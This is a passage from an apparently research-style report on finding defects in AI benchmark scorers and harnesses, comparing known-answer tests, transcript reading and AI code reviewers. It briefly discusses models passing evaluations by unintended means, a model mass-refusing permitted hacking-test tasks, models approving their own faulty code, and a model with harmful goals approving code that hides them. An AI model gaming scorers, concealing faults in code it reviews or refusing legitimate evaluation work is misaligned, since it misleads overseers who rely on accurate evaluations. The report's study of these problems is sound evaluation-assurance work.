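A rough sorting of SciCode's 262 defects, based on its detailed counts, gives 54 coding errors, 51 wrong reference answers and 157 others. The coding errors include tests that required more precision than the computer had, and nine of the wrong reference answers contradicted the instructions. Most of the others were instructions that left out a necessary choice or contained garbled text.

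| Kind of defect | In SciCode | Examples from other audits | Could a code reviewer catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding errors in tests and scorers | 54 | "15.0" marked wrong; CVE-Bench's false successes | Often |
| Wrong reference answers | 51 | Wrong answer keys in GSM8K | Rarely, without knowing the subject |
| Poor test design or unclear wording | 157 | The do-nothing pass in τ-bench; F1 in R-Judge | Sometimes, by asking how a useless model would score |
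| Mistakes by an LLM judge | Not applicable | False alarms in the MLCommons benchmark | Only if the judge's instructions or input are wrong |

Hu and colleagues classed 85 of the 262 defects as visible without scientific knowledge. A good engineer might also recognise up to 44 more by questioning an impossibly strict tolerance, a test that depends on one sequence of random numbers, or a reference answer that contradicts the instructions. Together these make up between a third and a half of the defects. If the engineer caught half of them, as reviewers did in the experiments with planted bugs, review would remove between a sixth and a quarter of all the defects.

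This estimate assumes that the reviewer sees everything, but reference answers often sit in data files that a reviewer may not open, and some defects appear only when an agent runs. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) separates its automated audits into those that examine only a benchmark's own materials and those that also examine what an agent produced and how the benchmark scored it.

Code review would probably do better on the agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined. Someone who asked the right question could have seen every fault in their table by looking at the code or the setup, except for OSWorld's broken websites. But the right question is much easier to think of after reading about the fault.

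### From public benchmarks to private harnesses

None of these audits covered the private code behind a frontier safety report, and the defect rates they found may not apply to it. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose popular public benchmarks. Private code has fewer users to report errors, but a company can pay engineers to maintain it. By contrast, Stanford University reported that many benchmark developers were reluctant to commit to continuous improvement even after hearing about the flaws.

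The auditors were looking for faults, and several were presenting a remedy, such as a checklist, a corrected benchmark or an auditing tool. A team that found none would have had less to publish. The published defect rates are therefore probably higher than the average across all evaluations.

Audits also miss defects, which lowers the defect rates they report. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this by planting defects in tools and running their automated checker on the tools. The checker missed most of the defects, usually because none of its trial runs triggered them, even though its rules covered them.

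## Other checks on scoring code: known-answer tests, transcript reading and AI reviewers

Code review takes time from people who are hard to find, and in experiments a typical reviewer misses about half of the planted bugs. An evaluator could reasonably object that other checks find more errors for less effort, such as running the scorer on outputs whose correct score is obvious or reading the models' transcripts from the test. AI reviewers strengthen the objection, because they can read every change for a few dollars.

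Other checks catch many errors, including some that no reviewer could find by reading code. But a check that runs the code finds only the errors that its inputs trigger, and an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the evaluator runs the harness on inputs whose correct score is already known. The simplest version uses an agent that does nothing. It costs almost nothing to run because it never calls a model, and it would have exposed the flaw that let empty answers pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Another version uses a solver that is always right, such as a script that submits the reference solution. If it scores less than 100%, the scorer is rejecting correct work.

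*Navital Gym* (2026), a set of agent tests based on Indian office work, uses two kinds of script to check its scoring. Its reference scripts should score 100%, and scripts that read nothing should solve no more than 25% of the tasks. On 50 payment tasks, a script that returned nothing solved none, as did one that always refused. A script that always gave the most common answer solved two.

These tests need more thought when the evaluation measures harmful behaviour. Suppose a scorer sends each reply to an LLM judge and records "safe" unless the judge flags it as harmful. If the model's server fails and the reply is empty, the judge flags nothing and the scorer records "safe". Each empty reply then lowers the reported rate of harm, as does counting a crashed run as harmless.

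| Test | Correct result | Result from the faulty scorer | Does it expose the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that returns nothing | No valid replies to score | 0% harmful | Yes |
| Agent that always refuses | 0% harmful | 0% harmful | No |
| Agent that always gives harmful help | 100% harmful | 100% harmful | No |
| Hand-labelled replies, none of them empty | Matches the labels | Matches the labels | No |
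| Hand-labelled replies, including an empty one | Empty reply gets no score | Empty reply is "safe" | Yes |
| Second scorer by another programmer | Empty replies get no score | Empty replies are "safe" | Only if the other programmer handled them correctly |

The do-nothing agent exposes this bug only if the evaluator has decided beforehand that an empty reply should get no score rather than 0%. An evaluator who considers a silent agent harmless will expect 0%, see 0% and conclude that the scorer works.

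*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a harness in which an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check. Chen was using τ-bench, which works out the correct final state of a database by resetting it and running the reference solution on it. The scoring function never restores the agent's version. This is harmless in τ-bench's own software, which doesn't read the database again, but Chen's harness scored each run separately after it had ended, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

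Correcting the error lowered the success rate across 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the top-scoring agent fell to third. A reviewer who read only the scoring function would have seen that it returned the correct value.

Chen then planted defects in scoring code and tried to catch them with eight checks. Three were known-answer tests: a do-nothing run must fail, the reference solution must pass, and an acceptable alternative spelling must pass. The other five tested for side effects, such as by scoring the same runs in a different order. The checks caught the defect in 54 of the 57 cases where it demonstrably changed the scorer's behaviour, and they raised no false alarms on the repaired code. All three misses involved the same defect, a scorer that hid its own crashes. Only the reordering check caught scorers whose verdicts depended on the order of the runs. These results are encouraging,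 but Chen chose both the defects and the checks, and could not apply the method to a second, independently written benchmark.

Testing a scorer only with agents that do everything right or nothing at all doesn't show how it treats work that is nearly right. On one set of Navital Gym's tax tasks, a script that read everything but made two mistakes scored 80%. For this reason, *MLOps-Bench* (2026) uses a plausible but faulty solution, which its tests must reject, instead of a do-nothing baseline.

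In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write new tests for programming tasks and kept only those that the reference solution passed. They used these tests to recheck 4,487 solutions that five benchmarks had accepted, and found that 34.4% violated a task requirement. The benchmarks had correct reference solutions, but their fixed tests covered only part of what the tasks required.

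Hand-labelled outputs can fill some of this gap. The most useful ones are awkward cases, such as an empty reply, a correct answer in an unusual format, or a reply long enough for the harness to shorten. They should go through the whole harness, including any code that shortens replies.

An evaluator can also label a random sample of real verdicts. If a bug affects 10% of verdicts, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong verdict. If it affects 1%, the chance is 26%, and the evaluator would need about 300 labels to reach 95%.

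An evaluator can sometimes know how an edit should affect an LLM judge's score without knowing the right score. For example, adding a polite greeting to a harmful reply shouldn't make it safe. *SANE* (2026) automates this approach, known as metamorphic testing, by creating altered texts suited to each judge. It first compares the judges with human labels, which is sensible because a judge that calls everything safe would also be perfectly consistent.

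A second implementation, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, works best for aggregation code. A short script can recalculate a rate from the saved verdicts and reveal a wrong denominator, unless both programmers misunderstood the metric in the same way. An LLM judge is a weaker second opinion on whether an agent completed a task. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study of 9,876 runs in which judges scored at most 0.65 at identifying failures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

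Passing these tests once doesn't guarantee that a scorer will work later. *Harness or Model?* (2026) required every scorer to pass the reference solution, fail the unchanged code and give the same verdict on repeated runs. The first full round of grading still produced 85 errors, because the disk was full. No reviewer could have found this problem by reading the code. But the harness reported the errors instead of turning them into scores, so the researchers could clear the disk and regrade the affected runs.

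### Reading transcripts

Known-answer tests use outputs that somebody thought of in advance, but transcripts, the full records of what models wrote and did, can reveal unexpected problems. In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from its private hacking tests, in which nine models each made ten attempts at 71 tasks.

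Staff first read a sample of failed attempts. They then measured the length of every transcript and counted the kinds of message and tool use. Finally, they searched for telling phrases and had GPT-4.1 look for particular kinds of statement in a smaller set of transcripts.

The most serious problem was that one model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. The transcripts of these attempts ran to about 800 messages each, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. It usually submitted the refusals as answers, and it called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scorer was right to reject the refusals, so a code reviewer would have found nothing wrong, but the resulting score could make the model look less capable than it was.

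The refusals may have been concentrated on certain tasks. If they had been spread at random, they would have mattered little, because the institute counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. The institute looked closely at one attempt on each of ten tasks that no model had solved, and in seven of those attempts this model hardly used its main tools. It concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve tasks it hadn't tried.

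Some other models gave up partway through and asked the user for help, although there was no user. Three models included a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages, when nearly every message should have had one. Two reasoning models barely used their reasoning mode even though the institute had set it to "high". The institute doesn't know how much higher the scores would have been without these problems.

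Scanning 90 long failed transcripts for ten kinds of statement cost about £300. Scanning all 6,390 transcripts at that rate would cost about £21,000, although the real cost would be lower because successful attempts were much shorter. A plot of transcript lengths and a simple phrase search both revealed the most serious problem, the refusals, without this expense.

In the institute's scans, GPT-4.1 read one message at a time and had no access to the models' hidden reasoning, and staff only spot-checked its labels. More generally, reading transcripts can't reveal an error in later steps, such as METR's slope penalty.

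Transcripts can also reveal faults in the software around a model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found through automated analysis that an agent supplied with τ-bench had real test tasks among its worked examples. The researchers removed that agent from their results.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators need to read transcripts even when their tests are well built, because predicting how an agent would behave outside the test requires looking at patterns across many runs, not just whether it passed or failed. The refusals in the UK institute's tests provide a simpler reason, since a well-built test can still give a misleading score when a model doesn't attempt it.

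Hamin and Edelman report that when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its past transcripts, it found some passing runs that did not reflect the skill the evaluators intended to measure. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends giving AI transcript reviewers the intended solution to each task. Without it, the reviewers often flagged legitimate approaches by mistake. They also had trouble telling whether a run had succeeded, so CAISI began giving them the result too.

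CAISI advises starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, then having people check the flags and refine the instructions. CAISI combines scores from several models because any one of them occasionally makes mistakes. Evaluators with private tests have to weigh this advice against the risk of leaking solutions, and CAISI suggests that test developers could share the solutions only on request.

### AI reviewers of evaluation code

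Inspect Evals uses AI to check both its code and its runs. When a contributor opens a pull request, Claude Code reads the changes, compares them with the project's checklist, looks for gaps in the tests and posts a summary. It is instructed to include doubtful issues, because maintainers find it easier to notice a petty comment than a missing one. The contributor must fix or justify each issue before the human review.

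This automatic review can't establish that an evaluation works, because Claude Code doesn't run the evaluation. It also leaves out existing faults unless the change touches them or makes them worse. The review could therefore miss an error that arises between new code and old code.

A separate workflow scans transcripts, by default for runs that failed because of outside faults, answer formatting or a refusal, and for runs that succeeded by unintended means. The project recommends scanning at least 100 samples and accepts an error rate of up to 10%, though it prefers 5% or less. A 10% error rate could easily change which side of a safety threshold a model's score falls on.

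Experiments with AI reviewers have produced very different detection rates, partly because the tasks differed.

| Experiment | What the AI reviewers had to find | Share found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* | 24 issues that experts had corrected in a bioinformatics benchmark | 54% by the best model, 83% by five together | Not measured directly |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 real bugs in open-source projects | 71.9% by the best model | Not measured |
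| Pereira and colleagues | 174 real bugs in Python projects | About 33% by the best systems | Not measured directly |
| Mahmud | 114 faulty pieces of hardware code | At least 96% by 11 of 12 models | 2% to 59% of correct code |

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* is the most relevant, because its AI reviewers read evaluation code. Each model received a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software setup, and looked for contradictions among them. Five models reviewed 50 tasks in under 12 minutes for less than $15. In another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, this method found 12 defects that nine subject experts and several rounds of human checking had missed. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12, including a scoring script that looked for drug names although the instructions required chemical structures in a text code.

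The models also reported 272 findings that matched none of the experts' corrections to the bioinformatics benchmark. The researchers sorted through all of them in under an hour. Most were general warnings or minor points, but 24 were strong candidates for real faults and covered five distinct problems. In one task, all five models flagged that the reference solution silently dropped two samples, which the experts hadn't flagged.

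Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on changes that had introduced real bugs. They counted a bug as found if it appeared among a reviewer's top five comments. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9%, at about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after merging the code, which is good evidence that AI review can add to human review. As in the repository studies, however, the test included only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

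The reviewers did worse on a company's private code, where bug detection fell by up to 25.5%. Bugs in the private code were less often visible in the changed lines alone, and the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible there. A private safety harness is probably more like this company's code than a popular open-source project.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates, mostly because it tested older models on harder bugs. All of the bugs had survived until after the code was merged. GPT-5-mini found about 34% of them, close to the 33% it found of the comparable bugs in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, and classed 78% of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that judged this reviewer by the quality of its comments would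 badly overestimate how many errors it catches.

Even a reviewer that catches most faults can be hard to use if it raises many false alarms. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models a specification and a short piece of hardware code and asked whether the code was correct. Together, the models rejected correct code 325 times and accepted faulty code 59 times. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models often judge that correct software fails its requirements.

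If 5 of every 100 scorer changes contain a defect, then at the error rates Mahmud measured, OpenAI's o4-mini would flag nearly all 5 faulty changes and about 15 correct ones. Only a quarter of its flags would be right. Claude Haiku 5.5 would flag nearly as many faulty changes but only about two correct ones. The best current models may therefore be practical as routine reviewers, at least for short code with a clear specification.

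Mahmud also found that planted bugs were easier to catch than real ones. On the same designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. An evaluator who tests an AI reviewer by swapping a few symbols in a scorer will therefore probably overestimate how well it catches real bugs. Errors from the project's own history would be a better test where possible.

### When the reviewer resembles the model under test

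Anthropic has disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 helped debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it. If the same model or a closely related one reviewed those fixes, it might share the author's misunderstanding. A model with harmful goals could also approve code that hides them. The experiments so far mostly concern honest mistakes rather than deliberate concealment.

*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models update old code and then judge whether the new version still behaved the same way. In 262 cases it didn't, and the model approved its own work in 83 of them (31.7%). Five models approved almost none of their own errors, while the other five approved between 20% and 100%. An evaluator can't assume that a model that writes good code will also check it well.

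*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated patches as more correct, and approved insecure patches more often, when the patches were presented as the models' own work. The effect on approvals was particularly strong when the patch came from an earlier turn of the same conversation. Starting a new conversation might reduce this bias, but it may not help much in finding errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found no significant difference between reviews in the original session and reviews in a fresh one.

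The usual reply is to use a different model as a reviewer. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a model from another developer found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the improvement may have come from a stronger reviewer. Song also couldn't verify some of the records for the original model's reviews.

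A review by a different model can make good code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models review and rewrite each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's solutions from 71.6% to 89.7%, but GPT-5.5 lowered the pass rate of Claude's from 91.4% to 82.8%. For scoring code, it is safer to let the AI reviewer comment and have a person decide on any edits.

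Different companies' models may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors were more common between models from the same developer, which supports choosing a reviewer from another developer. But it also found that shared errors were more common between more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. None of the three papers measured reviews of scoring code, but they suggest that agreement among five models is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent reviewers.

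Known-answer tests also reduce the problem, because a do-nothing agent's result doesn't depend on any model's judgment. This advantage shrinks if the same model writes the scorer, the tests and the expected results. A person should therefore set the expected results and read a random sample of the changes that the AI reviewer approved. Checking only the changes it flagged would reveal its false alarms but not the errors it missed.

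### Matching the check to the defect

The cheapest useful check depends on where the error is.

| Defect | Check most likely to expose it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer passes an agent that did nothing | Do-nothing agent, with the correct result decided beforehand | Evidence: Chen's planted defects |
| Scorer rejects correct answers | Reference solution and alternative correct answers | Evidence: Chen's planted defects |
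| Scorer accepts work that is nearly right | Plausible wrong solution | Partial evidence: Yao and colleagues' rechecked solutions |
| Verdict depends on the order of runs | Scoring the same runs in another order | Evidence: Chen's planted defects |
| Harness shortens replies before judging them | Long labelled reply sent through the whole harness | Judgement |
| Wrong denominator or average | Separate calculation from a few invented verdicts | Judgement |
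| Model refuses, gives up or lacks a working tool | Phrase searches and transcript reading | Evidence: the UK institute's transcripts |
| Scorer contradicts the task's instructions | AI reviewer that sees all the task's files | Evidence: *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* |
| Reference answer is scientifically wrong | Reviewer who knows the subject | Evidence: the SciCode audit |
| Statistical method is unsuitable | Statistician who questions the method | Judgement, based on METR's correction |

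The first six rows largely support the objection to relying on code review, since a computer can run those checks every time the code changes. The checks in the last two rows need a person with the right knowledge. Human reviewers also have to notice which tests are missing, because a test suite only covers the cases someone included.

A team changing a scorer could combine these checks in four steps. No known study has tested the whole procedure, and some steps have better support than others.

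1. The author runs a do-nothing agent, an always-right solver, a plausible wrong solution and a few awkward labelled outputs. Chen's experiment supports the first two, and Yao and colleagues' results show why the third is worth adding. Writing down the expected results beforehand is a matter of judgement, but it prevents an evaluator from accepting 0% just because it looks reassuring.

2. A technical reviewer follows one normal run and one broken run from the model's output to the final figure, including any older code that the change affects. Experiments support having a second person read the code, but nobody has tested this way of reading on scorers. An AI reviewer, preferably from another developer, can comment first. Yang and colleagues' results support using it alongside a person.

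3. A domain reviewer confirms what should count as a success and reads a random sample of verdicts, with extra attention to those that make the model look safe. The SciCode audit supports using a subject expert, because most of its scoring defects required specialist knowledge to recognise. Thirty verdicts would usually reveal a common error, but the right number depends on how rare an error the team needs to catch.

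4. The team rescores every affected result with the old and new versions, and someone reads the transcripts whose verdicts changed. This can be cheap if the team has saved its outputs. Chen corrected 4,320 runs by replaying the recorded actions, without calling any model. A change to the prompt or the tools requires new runs, and deciding which older models are worth testing again is a matter of judgement.

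A team that can't carry out all four steps every time could use the domain reviewer only for changes to what counts as a success. It shouldn't skip the tests or the rescoring just because an edit is short, as the corrected text pattern in *Safety Under Scaffolding* shows.
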